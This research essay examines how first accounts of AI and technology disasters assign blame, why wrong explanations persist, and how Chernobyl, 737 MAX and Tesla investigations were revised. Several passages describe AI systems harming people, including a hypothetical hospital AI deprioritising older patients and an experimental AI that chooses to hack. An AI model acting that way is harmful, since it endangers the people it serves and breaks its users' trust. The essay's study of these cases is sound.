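Brantner and Saurwein (2021), in *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility*, drew a random sample of Austrian news from 1991 to 2018 and found 1,176 articles that dealt with automation, robots, algorithms or AI. Only 161 of these, or 13.7 per cent, contained claims about who was responsible for a problem or for solving it, though the share had risen to about a quarter by 2018. People from business and industry made 32 per cent of the 296 claims, scientists and educators 31 per cent, journalists 21 per cent, politicians 5 per cent, and individuals who spoke for no organisation 1 per cent.

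Industry was also the most frequent target, with 132 of the 296 claims. Half of those 132 came from industry itself. The speakers took responsibility themselves in 37 of them and assigned it to someone else in industry in the other 29. Much of the Austrian coverage was about what ought to happen in future, which may be why these speakers look more candid than most companies in the cases above. A company loses little by saying in advance that industry must act responsibly, but after an accident a victim's lawyer could quote the same sentence in court.

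Only 7 per cent of the Austrian claims targeted individuals, such as users and parents, while 40 per cent of stories about Tay blamed users. The two studies counted different things, and the Tay study covered only one chatbot, but the gap suggests that studies of general AI news may be a poor guide to what reporters write after an incident.

Brantner and Saurwein also cite British and American studies in which business sources dominated AI coverage, and another American study in which civil society groups and governments were more likely than industry to raise problems with technology. A reporter who can reach only the company by the deadline will therefore probably hear less about what might be wrong with the product. This is an inference, since the Austrian study did not compare stories written in the first hours with later ones.

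### Companies that do not answer

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) used the AI Incident Database in *From Incidents to Insights*. The database collects public reports, mostly from the news, of cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. In March 2025 it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports.

Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged some reports as "responses", meaning official public statements from whoever allegedly developed or deployed the AI system. They had tagged 163 reports from 48 incidents. When Richards and colleagues read these, they found that only five fitted the definition. (One passage of their paper gives the total as 64 instead of 163, but they also say that 97 per cent did not fit, which agrees with 163.)

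The five included Microsoft's apology for Tay, a report on a security robot that ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre, and Google's statement about inaccurate historical images from its Gemini chatbot. In each case the company could hardly have denied what had happened. In the statements, the companies promised to improve but did not explain what they had learned or what they would change.

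When journalists or regulators asked companies for an explanation, the companies often blamed the user or a third party. After reports that *Sports Illustrated* had run articles by invented authors, its publisher said that another company had supplied the articles and assured it that humans wrote them. A hospital found that a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made far more errors than its developer had advertised. The developer replied that customers could adapt the program to their own practice.

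Fear of having to pay damages could explain these replies. But Richards and colleagues did not measure how much each company stood to lose, and a company that blames its supplier may be right. Comparing Microsoft with OpenAI gives weak evidence for the same explanation. Microsoft, which faced no obvious regulation over Tay, took "full responsibility" within days, whereas OpenAI blamed misuse when Adam Raine's parents sued it over his death. Only the OpenAI case involved a death and a lawsuit, so many things besides liability could account for the difference.

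The five official statements are also a poor measure of how often companies speak, because the database depends on volunteers, covers mostly English-language news, and began tagging responses late. A company may have published an explanation that nobody submitted.

### Known culprits and powerful victims

Incidents in the database were less likely to have a tagged response when the same organisation had developed and deployed the AI, even though it could not pass questions on to another party. These incidents made up about 45 per cent of the database but only 33 per cent of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which both the developer and the deployer were unknown made up 9.4 per cent of the database but 29 per cent of those with a response.

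About 80 per cent of the incidents with unknown culprits involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. There was no company to quote, so the reports that the editors tagged recorded what victims, schools and legislators had said. Reports therefore seem to include more of other people's accounts when the culprit is unknown, which does not mean that anonymous developers are more open. The numbers are also small, since 29 per cent of 48 incidents is about 14.

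At a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, students circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates in 2023. The first response in the database is a letter from one parent to the others, urging them to demand more from the school. The police had recovered no images and could not say who had made them. Public debate about such cases has focused on punishing whoever made the images. Richards and colleagues point out that it has largely overlooked the social media companies, whose services let people share deepfakes without saying where they came from.

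The paper explains the silence of known companies mainly by power. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, an organisation had harmed users of an AI it both developed and deployed. Authorities held the organisation to account in three of these, partly under existing trading and data laws. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial. Victims that are organisations may get a better response, even without a regulator's help. Microsoft answered the Tay affair with a blog post, but when its AI harmed an organisation, it opened an investigation within a month. The paper calls this evidence tentative, which is fair given so few incidents.

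The victim's identity might also affect whom reporters blame. People often blame the driver of a partly automated car, who may be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they had little control over. But after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, a journalist asked why Tesla was "allowed to provide a system it admits is a beta". Richards and colleagues see a similar shift in blame in other crashes involving emergency vehicles. However, the journalist also noted that this was the third such crash, and may have blamed Tesla because the crashes kept happening rather than because this one involved a police car.

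### Who gets the blame in experiments

Experimenters can change one detail of a story and keep the rest the same. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three experiments with 1,153 American participants in total. In the first, a company's AI rejected a job applicant called Taylor. In the second and third, a hospital's AI decided that Taylor's case was not urgent, despite symptoms of a heart attack or, in some versions of the third experiment, kidney failure. After a long wait, Taylor either received medication or died.

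The AI gave no reason for its decision, an ordinary one such as Taylor's lack of experience, or a discriminatory one such as Taylor being a woman. Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI, its developer and its user (the company or hospital that relied on it) deserved.

The table below lists the size of each effect, in the order of the experiments, as partial eta squared. This is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for, once the variation due to the other factors is removed. By convention, an effect of 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

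| What differed between participants | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason the AI gave (experiments 1, 2, 3) | 0.01, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.17, 0.06, 0.07 | 0.08, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Whether Taylor died (experiments 2, 3) | 0.02, 0.04 | 0.02, 0.03 | 0.07, 0.08 |
| Whether the participant mentioned the developer or user (experiments 1, 2, 3) | 0.04, 0.08, 0.06 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.01 |

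The experimenters varied the details behind the first two rows, so those rows are good evidence of cause and effect within the experiments. A discriminatory reason increased blame mainly for the developer, and a death increased it mainly for the hospital. An ordinary explanation did not change how much anyone was blamed. Lima and colleagues suggest that people consider what each party controls: a developer decides how the AI reaches its decisions, while a hospital decides whether to rely on it.

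If this is true outside the laboratory, the first detail to become public could influence the first explanation. If people heard only that infusion pumps had killed forty patients in one night, they would probably blame the hospital. If they learned from a leaked log that the AI had given lower priority to older patients, they would be more likely to blame its maker.

### What people say about the machine

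The third row of the table needs more caution because it comes from what participants chose to write. After rating the AI, they explained their rating in their own words. A keyword search found that 37 to 44 per cent of them, depending on the experiment, mentioned the developer or user. Participants who mentioned neither blamed the AI more.

People may blame a machine less once they think of the humans behind it. But the participants gave their ratings before they wrote their explanations, so those who had already decided that the AI was blameless might have mentioned the programmer to justify their rating. In the third experiment, Lima and colleagues tried to test a related idea by telling some participants that the AI had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how much control participants thought the developer had, so it did not work as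 a test of that idea.

Carro and Lagnado found that adding the developer to a story left ratings of the AI unchanged. This counts against the idea that simply naming the developer makes people blame the AI less. But they asked how much each party had caused the harm, which is slightly different from how much blame each deserved.

Lima and colleagues also sorted the participants' written explanations by hand. Participants who stressed the machine's part in the decision blamed it about 1.8 points more on the seven-point scale, other things being equal, and those who rejected the idea of blaming a machine blamed it about 1.4 points less. A statistical model that included these attitudes accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in blame for the AI, compared with about 3 per cent without them.

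That comparison makes people's attitude to blaming machines look far more important than anything that happened to Taylor, but it is partly circular. The researchers counted an explanation such as "the system is to blame" as a sign that the participant thought machines could be blamed, when anyone who wrote this was only restating a high rating. A better test would be to ask people, some weeks before they read about any harm, what they think about blaming machines.

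### Sharing the controls, and seeing a mind

In many accidents, a person and a machine are both partly in control. Awad and colleagues (2020), in "Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes", asked participants about car crashes of this kind. When only one of the two had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

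The Uber crash in Tempe was close to the second situation, since Vasquez was not watching the road and the software failed to predict Herzberg's path. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, which seems to fit the result, but criminal law makes it much easier to charge a driver than to charge a company over its software. The experiment also cannot explain why the police chief first pointed to Herzberg.

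Joo (2024), in "It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine", found that participants who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more. They blamed the company less when the AI was human-like, but only if they had to divide the blame. A headline usually has space for one culprit, which is similar to dividing the blame, while an official report can criticise everyone. A human-like AI may therefore reduce blame on its maker more in the headlines than in the final report, though Joo's experiments did not test this.

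Experiments disagree about whether people blame the AI more than the humans around it, probably because the stories differ. People blamed the company more than the AI in the "Dr. A.I." experiment, but they blamed the AI more than its user in Carro and Lagnado's stories in which the AI chose to hack. An AI that chooses to commit a crime invites more blame than one that gives bad advice. So a result from one kind of AI harm may not apply to another, and certainly not to a disaster whose cause is unknown.

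### Stories the audience already knows

European newspapers had several standard explanations for AI errors before chatbots became popular. Barassi, Scharenberg and colleagues studied over 500 French, German and British articles from the two years starting in February 2020. The articles that covered errors often treated AI as a disappointing technology that could not understand people. Journalists, especially in Britain, often blamed errors on wider problems such as systemic racism. In health stories, they mostly blamed the lack of a "human factor", and only a few of these stories dealt with an actual malfunction.

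American newspapers may also look beyond individuals. Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI* (2026) found that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* attributed responsibility for generative AI's ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. These European and American studies concern coverage of a technology's problems in general. The coverage of Tay suggests that reporters can quickly find individuals to blame when there are obvious candidates, though a reader used to the more general coverage might look for social causes after a disaster.

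Some critics also object to stories that treat the chatbot as a character with motives. The Present Age's *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* argues that reporters covering Bing's chatbot in 2023 told a story about a lovelorn AI when they should have asked Microsoft why it had released an unready product. The complaint is reasonable for some famous episodes, but such language is not typical of AI news. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examined 18,032 English-language articles published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Language that gave AI a human-like mind was present but not dominant, and it varied more between outlets than between regions. A reader's first impression of an incident may therefore depend partly on which outlet they read.

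The stories people are familiar with also change over time. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) grouped the reports in the AI Incident Database by topic in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, a student project that was not peer-reviewed. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent between 2015 and 2018. By 2023 there were many more reports about chatbots and deepfakes, though self-driving cars remained a distinct topic throughout. Someone who hears today that an AI has caused a disaster probably thinks first of a chatbot, but ten years ago they might have thought of a car or a robot.

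Experiments give firmer evidence that one AI system's failure affects how people see the next. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in "Algorithmic Transference", told participants about mistakes by AI systems and by people working for governments. Participants generalized more from one AI's failure to another AI than from one person's failure to another person. The paper's explanation is that AI systems seem more alike than people do.

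"The AI Double Standard" (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) similarly found that when an AI assistant behaved immorally, participants thought worse of AI assistants in general. In the first of its two experiments, a human assistant's immoral behaviour damaged the reputation of human assistants about as much. In the second, where the assistant had a name, the effect remained for AIs but disappeared for humans. So whether people apply a double standard depends on how the assistant is described.

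After the attack on Hugging Face, such a spillover could have made people more likely to suspect that AI caused the outages that November. But participants in these experiments knew that one AI had failed and then judged another. They did not have to decide whether AI had caused an unexplained event. Spillover could also be reasonable, depending on how similar the systems are. If several companies use the same model, a fault in one system is good evidence about the others. But a fault in a hospital's pump controller is poor evidence about an air traffic tool that works very differently.

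### From invented cases to real ones

Participants in an experiment can blame only the parties they are asked about. In *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems*, Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2023) instead studied tweets from the month after real events, including the fatal Uber crash, a Tesla crash, Amazon's biased hiring program and a British algorithm that predicted exam grades. For comparison, they added events without AI, such as ordinary road accidents and university admissions scandals. They collected 23,789 tweets and read a sample of 1,342, of which 563 attributed responsibility to someone or something.

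The most common targets of blame in the tweets were the algorithm (28 per cent), the company (13 per cent), the government (12 per cent) and "the system" around them (11 per cent). There were ten kinds of target in all, including the media and the data used to train an AI, whereas Lima and colleagues had asked about three. An experiment that leaves out the government or "the system" may therefore exaggerate how much people blame the parties it includes.

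At least two laboratory findings seem to carry over to the tweets. People blame algorithms directly, even without an experimenter asking them to. Experiments have also found that people judge machines more by results and humans more by intentions. Similarly, tweets about events involving AI mentioned ability and bad results more often, while tweets about events without AI more often mentioned duty, intent and foreseeable harm.

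The sample mixed tweets about AI-generated art with tweets about fatal crashes, so it cannot show how much each kind of event contributed to these patterns. Franklin and colleagues warn that the results may reflect peculiarities of the events they chose. For example, only six of the 563 attributions concerned a victim, although Tempe's police chief had pointed to Herzberg the day after the Uber crash. The people tweeting about Uber may have rejected the chief's account, or the sample may have included few tweets about Uber.

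Neither the tweets nor the experiments show how people explain a harm in the hours when nobody knows what happened. Lima and colleagues told participants what the AI had decided and whether the patient had died, so they didn't have to guess at the facts before assigning blame. The tweets span a month, and people wrote many of them after reading the news. In a closer test, participants would learn of a harm with an unknown cause, read statements from the company, the victim and an outside expert in different orders, and say after each one whom they suspected.

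### Conditions that occur together

Even with real first accounts, it is hard to tell which condition mattered, because several usually occur at once. After Tay's failure, Microsoft held the internal records, could answer reporters immediately and had a product to protect. Any of these might explain why its account spread. The table separates the claims that the studies and cases support from those that remain reasonable guesses.

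| Condition | Supported | Only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence | In several well-documented cases, early accounts followed the speaker's own records | The same is true of most incidents |
| Whom reporters can quote | Industry and scientists made most of the claims about responsibility in Austrian news | Tight deadlines give companies a bigger say |
| Who would be liable | Companies often blame others when reporters or regulators question them | They do so because they fear paying damages |
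| Who was harmed | A death increases blame, especially for the organisation using the AI | Powerful victims change whom the public blames |
| Which stories people know | One AI's failure makes people think worse of other AIs | It also makes them suspect AI when the cause is unknown |

Cases in which only some of the conditions hold are more helpful. Tempe's police had neither built nor been testing the Uber car, but their chief still blamed the victim within a day, relying on a misleadingly dark video and the driver's account. Hugging Face, itself a victim, described a hostile outsider because its records showed an intrusion but not who was behind it. The French prosecutor was almost as quick to accuse the Germanwings co-pilot, two days after the crash, but he had the cockpit recording and his accusation was correct.

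All three followed the evidence they had, and the two with incomplete evidence went wrong about what it didn't cover. People can therefore give a wrong first explanation without fearing a lawsuit. Liability may matter more later, when a company has seen evidence against its first explanation and has to decide whether to withdraw it.

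## How long does a first explanation last, and what does a wrong one cost?

When a company withdraws its first explanation of a harm, some of the people who heard that explanation continue to rely on it. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s and call it the continued influence effect. Institutions can also be slow to change their explanations, often because the people who could correct them lack the records or answer to whoever gave the original explanation. Meanwhile, innocent people may go to prison, or the same harm may happen again.

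### A fire in a warehouse

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire, presented as if the news were still coming in. They first read that a closet had held cans of paint and gas cylinders, which suggested carelessness, and later that the closet had been empty. When asked what might have caused the explosions, many still mentioned the paint and gas.

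According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, the effect appears even in people who demonstrably remember the correction, so forgetting does not explain it. Johnson and Seifert corrected the message immediately for some participants, giving them little time to build on the false cause. Those participants still drew as many conclusions from it as the ones who learned the truth later.

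Participants relied on the paint and gas more when these explained the fire than when they had only been mentioned in passing. In another experiment, Johnson and Seifert gave some participants a different cause, arson, along with the correction, and these participants relied on the closet less. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a review of such research, suggests that people understand an event as a chain of causes, and that they fall back on the old story when a correction removes one link without replacing it, because the corrected story is incomplete.

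If an official at the hospital whose pumps killed forty patients says only that there was no intruder, the deaths remain unexplained. People will find it easier to stop believing in an intruder if the official can add that the AI system was following an instruction to keep reported pain low. But officials often know that an explanation is wrong long before they know the right one. After the flash crash of 2010, regulators discounted the theory that a typing error had caused it within two days, but they needed almost five months to publish a full explanation.

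Reviews disagree about how much misinformation still affects people's beliefs after a correction. "Debunking" (Chan and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples and found a large remaining effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. "A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction" (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of only r = −0.05 (p = 0.045), or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The two reviews drew on different sets of studies. It is fairly safe to conclude from them that misinformation tends to keep some influence after a correction, but the size of that influence remains uncertain.

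Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, and worse after a delay or after the misinformation had been repeated many times. The result about delay doesn't necessarily contradict Johnson and Seifert, whose "late" correction came only a few messages later in the same sitting, while a false account of a disaster can circulate for years.

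Whether a claim is negative or positive may also affect how long its influence lasts. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* reports an experiment in which negative misinformation still affected people's attitudes after a correction, while positive misinformation did not. The corrections reduced both effects by about the same amount, but the negative claims had a stronger effect to begin with. Most first accounts of a disaster accuse somebody, so they are probably closer to the negative claims.

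The experimenters meant all these participants to believe the corrections they read. In a real disaster, a correction may be false or self-serving. The maker of the Therac-25, for example, assured hospitals that its machine could not have burned anyone. It is reasonable to keep suspecting the machine after such a denial.

### The operators of Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test of its emergency power supply. That August, Soviet scientists presented their explanation to foreign experts in Vienna. A few days before the meeting, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Blame Rushed Testing at Chernobyl* (1986) described an official summary of the explanation, according to which operators hurrying to finish the test ignored the rules and clear signs of trouble. The Soviets also admitted in their report that the reactor had flaws. Even so, in the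 same newspaper's *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, a safety analyst at the International Atomic Energy Agency said the accident "certainly was human error".

The foreign experts were impressed. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) called the presentation "very frank". In the week after the meeting, the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) wrote the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The group attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", made worse by features of the reactor. It also warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be correct in every detail.

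INSAG-1 described one of the reactor's main weaknesses. Under some conditions, steam bubbles in the cooling water sped up the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam and sped it up further. But the advisers did not know about a serious defect in the control rods, because the Soviet scientists had not told them.

Operators shut down a reactor by inserting rods that absorb neutrons. At Chernobyl, most of these rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. If an operator then pressed the emergency button, the graphite moved down and displaced this water before the absorbing part could take effect. The shutdown could therefore briefly increase power in the lower part of the core.

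Analysts outside the Soviet Union came to suspect the rods by working through the Soviet figures. Some found that the steam bubbles alone could hardly have produced such a sharp rise in power, so they looked for another contributing cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the defect at a conference in 1987.

INSAG published its revised account, INSAG-7, in November 1992 as the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident*. INSAG now gave more weight to the reactor's design and re-examined the operators' supposed violations.

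| What INSAG-1 held against the operators | What INSAG-7 concluded |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | There was no such rule, though there should have been |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had authorised this, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor anyway |
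| They ran too much water through the pumps | No rule forbade running all eight pumps, but the flow through some was too high |
| They left too few control rods in the core | This was a real violation, but they did not understand how dangerous it was |

The last of these was even more dangerous than INSAG-1 had suggested, because it strengthened the effect of the steam bubbles. But the equipment that calculated the safety margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

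In INSAG-7, the advisers still thought some of the operators' actions were "most ill judged", and criticised them for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. They also wrote that nobody knew for certain what had started the surge. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, objected in Nuclear Engineering International to the new report's claim about the temperature of the cooling water. He said he had told the IAEA in 1987 that this claim was false.

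Much of the new evidence came from two Soviet reports that INSAG-7 reproduces. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl, chaired the commission that wrote one of them for the Soviet nuclear regulator. He told Nuclear Engineering International that the institutes that designed the reactor refused to hand over the data recorded before the explosion. His team got it from the Supreme Court, which had kept the evidence from the criminal investigation.

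Steinberg has a side in this dispute, but a document from 1986 supports him on an important point. The CPSU Politburo's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) consists of working notes from a meeting of the Soviet leadership on 3 July, more than seven weeks before the Vienna meeting. The notes record that the head of the government's investigation told Mikhail Gorbachev and his colleagues that the control rods could strengthen the reaction as they entered the core, though he still ranked the operators' mistakes as the key cause. So the Soviet leadership already knew about the defect that INSAG-1 left out, and the foreign experts could not weigh it against the operators' mistakes because nobody had told them about it.

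Much of the harm from the first account fell on the operators and managers. In July 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, its chief engineer and Dyatlov to ten years in a labour camp. It is less clear that the account delayed repairs, since Steinberg says that a programme to improve safety at the remaining reactors of this type began in May and June 1986. The government could blame the operators in public while engineers worked on the design.

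Secrecy before the accident probably did more harm. Engineers had discovered the problem with the rods at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised to correct it, but did not. Chernobyl's director told the Politburo that he and his colleagues had not known about a similar accident at Leningrad in 1975.

Steinberg thinks that most people still remember the Soviet explanation of the Chernobyl accident. INSAG-7 gave a different cause, but it was a technical report published six years after the accident and was unlikely to reach everyone who had seen the 1986 headlines.

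### The months between two crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner from the 1960s. Its larger engines made it handle differently in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pointing up too steeply. One faulty sensor could activate MCAS, and the pilots' manual did not mention it.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Because of a faulty sensor, the plane's automated flight-control software, MCAS, had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Within days, Boeing and the FAA, which had certified the plane as safe, reminded pilots of an existing procedure that would stop such movements, but they did not name MCAS. After Indonesian investigators published their preliminary report in late November,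 Boeing pointed out that the pilots on the plane's previous flight had used the procedure, and that the investigators had not reported whether the pilots of flight 610 had.

The previous flight could support either explanation. Its crew had faced the same fault and landed safely, so pilots could evidently overcome it. But the plane had now malfunctioned on two flights in a row. The public learned only in March 2019 that a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit had helped the earlier crew.

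In December 2018 the FAA privately estimated that if Boeing left MCAS unchanged, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes over about 45 years, an average of one every three years. Good Morning America reported the estimate, which House Democrats released a year later. It included planes that Boeing had yet to build, and airlines had fewer than 400 of the planes by early 2019, so a crash in the next few months would have seemed much less likely than the average suggests. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing revised the software.

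On 10 March 2019, about three months after the estimate, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after many other countries had done so.

Talk of pilot error did not cause the delay by itself. The FAA's analysts had concluded that MCAS was dangerous, so the agency did not think that the pilots were the whole problem. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives other causes of the two crashes, including engineers' faulty assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation in which they received about 600,000 pages of records. Any of these failings could have kept the planes in the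 air even if no one had publicly criticized the pilots.

But the emphasis on pilots made a reminder look like an adequate remedy. If a competent crew could be relied on to handle the fault, the planes could keep flying until the new software was ready. That would not be safe if the crew had only seconds to work out what was happening. According to Good Morning America, the NTSB found that multiple alarms had bombarded the pilots in both crashes.

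The pilots in the Ethiopian crash at first followed the procedure in the reminder, according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report. They switched off the motor that MCAS was using, but then could not move the controls by hand and switched the motor back on. The NTSB later complained that the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance, so the pilots' part is still in dispute. But the crash showed that relying on the procedure was unsafe. At a congressional hearing two months after the crash, the committee's senior Republican, Sam Graves, still said that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

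### One Tesla crash, two conclusions

Investigators with much the same facts can also disagree about a crash. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned across the path of a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The car passed under the truck, and the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown, died. Jack Stilgoe traces the explanations that followed in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*.

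Florida police blamed the truck driver for not giving way. Tesla, which revealed the crash on 30 June, called it exceptional and stressed that drivers were responsible for driving safely. The car's records showed that Autopilot had been on for 37 and a half minutes of the journey and that Brown's hands had been off the wheel for 37 of them. Investigators calculated that he would have had at least ten seconds to react if he had seen the truck.

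The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, closed its investigation in January 2017 without ordering one. It considered separately what each part of Autopilot was designed to do. The automatic brakes were meant to prevent rear-end collisions, so a truck crossing the road was outside their "expected performance capabilities". NHTSA mainly advised drivers to read the manual and know the system's limits.

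The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, concluded in September 2017 that Autopilot's design was one of the causes of the crash, because it had let Brown stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. An NTSB staff member said Tesla had done little to restrict Autopilot to the kinds of road it was meant for.

These findings can both be true, because a braking system can work as designed while the car as a whole makes it easy for the driver to stop watching the road. NHTSA was deciding whether the car had a defect that justified a recall, while the NTSB was investigating why the crash happened. But readers of NHTSA's report would mainly want to instruct drivers, while readers of the NTSB's would want to change the car.

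Stilgoe thinks that NHTSA missed a chance to learn something more widely useful, and suspects that it might have framed the crash differently if a pedestrian had died. After the crash, Tesla made Autopilot rely more on radar and lock out drivers who ignored its warnings. Stilgoe criticizes this as the "privatization of learning", because Tesla decided from its own data what had gone wrong and what to change. An NTSB staff member, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, explained that the agency had enough data to tell that the car had not detected the truck, but not enough to tell why.

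In Tesla's defence, it could send new software to every car within months, probably much faster than a public process would have produced new rules. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, also argued that critics should compare Autopilot with human drivers, who kill far more people. But Tesla had not proved that Autopilot was safer than the average driver, and even a safer system can have a fault worth correcting.

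In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a road in Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver. The NTSB again found that Autopilot's design had allowed the driver to stop paying attention. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's safeguards might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA had reached a view close to the NTSB's almost seven years after its own first report, and after many more crashes.

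### What it took to change the account

| Case | Access to records | Independent investigation | Repeat of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Steinberg's team needed the court's evidence | The regulator's commission and foreign analysts supplied it | None |
| 737 MAX | Congress got most of the internal records after the second crash | The NTSB and others examined Boeing's assumptions about pilots | The FAA grounded the planes only after a second crash |
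| Tesla | The NTSB had the driving data but could not tell why detection failed | The NTSB blamed the design after 16 months but could not order a recall | A similar death and many other crashes came before the recall |

People with access to the records may withhold evidence if they want to protect someone. The Soviet government knew about the problem with Chernobyl's control rods in 1986, and the FAA had an estimate of the 737 MAX's danger in 2018. An independent investigator is more likely to publish such evidence, but may have no power to act on it. The NTSB identified a weakness in the design of Tesla's Autopilot in 2017, but the cars stayed on the road with much the same weakness.

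A repeat of the harm is often persuasive evidence against the first explanation, but it is the most harmful way to get that evidence. It took another overdose to discredit the idea that a single programming error explained the Therac-25 accidents. But a repeat helps only if someone compares the cases and looks for what they have in common. With Horizon, the Post Office took each new shortfall for another theft.

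A first explanation can also be revised quickly. OpenAI's first account of the attack on Hugging Face lasted five weeks, until outside investigators it had invited reported a different motive. Neither the Soviet institutes nor the Post Office would willingly have allowed an outside investigation.

These cases cannot be used to work out how long a wrong explanation usually lasts, because they are well known only because somebody eventually overturned the first account. If nobody had obtained the evidence against it, the wrong explanation would still look correct.

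Waiting for a repeat could be especially dangerous with AI. The second 737 MAX crash came more than four months after the first, but thousands of copies of an AI model may be running at once with the same fault, so a repeat could come much sooner. The operator may be able to switch off every copy within minutes, but may not do so if people have already accepted an explanation that blames something else.

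## Do early harms lead to safeguards?

In AI governance, a warning shot is a harm or near miss, short of a global catastrophe, that makes people take larger risks from AI more seriously. In July 2026, many people called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot before anyone could know whether it would change what companies and governments did. Political scientists have studied for four decades whether oil spills, earthquakes and nuclear accidents lead to such changes. Some disasters lead to new laws, but many bring only brief attention.

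### Focusing events

The American political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. Specialists may have known about the problem for years. In Kingdon's theory, a law becomes likely when officials take a problem seriously, someone has a solution ready, and the political mood favours it, but a disaster may bring about only the first of these conditions.

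Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition so that researchers could measure such events. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) repeats his definition of a "potential" focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time, which leaves the people responsible little time to play it down. Birkland added "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much influence an event will have.

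The attack on Hugging Face meets most of these conditions, but it injured nobody, and DeLeo and colleagues list severity among the things that make an event influential. They also list suddenness, together with claims that nobody could have foreseen the event. Such claims also let the people responsible blame chance instead of their own failings. OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented", which may have drawn attention to the attack but away from the warnings its staff had seen since May.

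The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 is a standard example of a disaster that led to a law. Oil spill legislation had stalled in Congress for years, but about 17 months after the spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers to have double hulls. American school shootings also get a great deal of attention but seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues say that campaigners on such divisive issues try to crowd out other accounts of the problem with their own.

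It also matters whether anyone is ready to argue for a solution. Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes and hurricanes in a 1996 article, and later also studied oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. In the article, he found that a community of scientists and engineers used each American earthquake to press for safer buildings and more research. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

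COVID-19 does not fit the definition well, because it was not sudden, unexpected by experts, or confined to one place. DeLeo and colleagues found that it profoundly affected what Congress and the press discussed, but that by early 2021 policymakers had learned little from it that they could apply to similar dangers. Delusions that grow in conversation with a chatbot are not sudden either. Cases accumulate over months, and there is no single day when everyone becomes alarmed.

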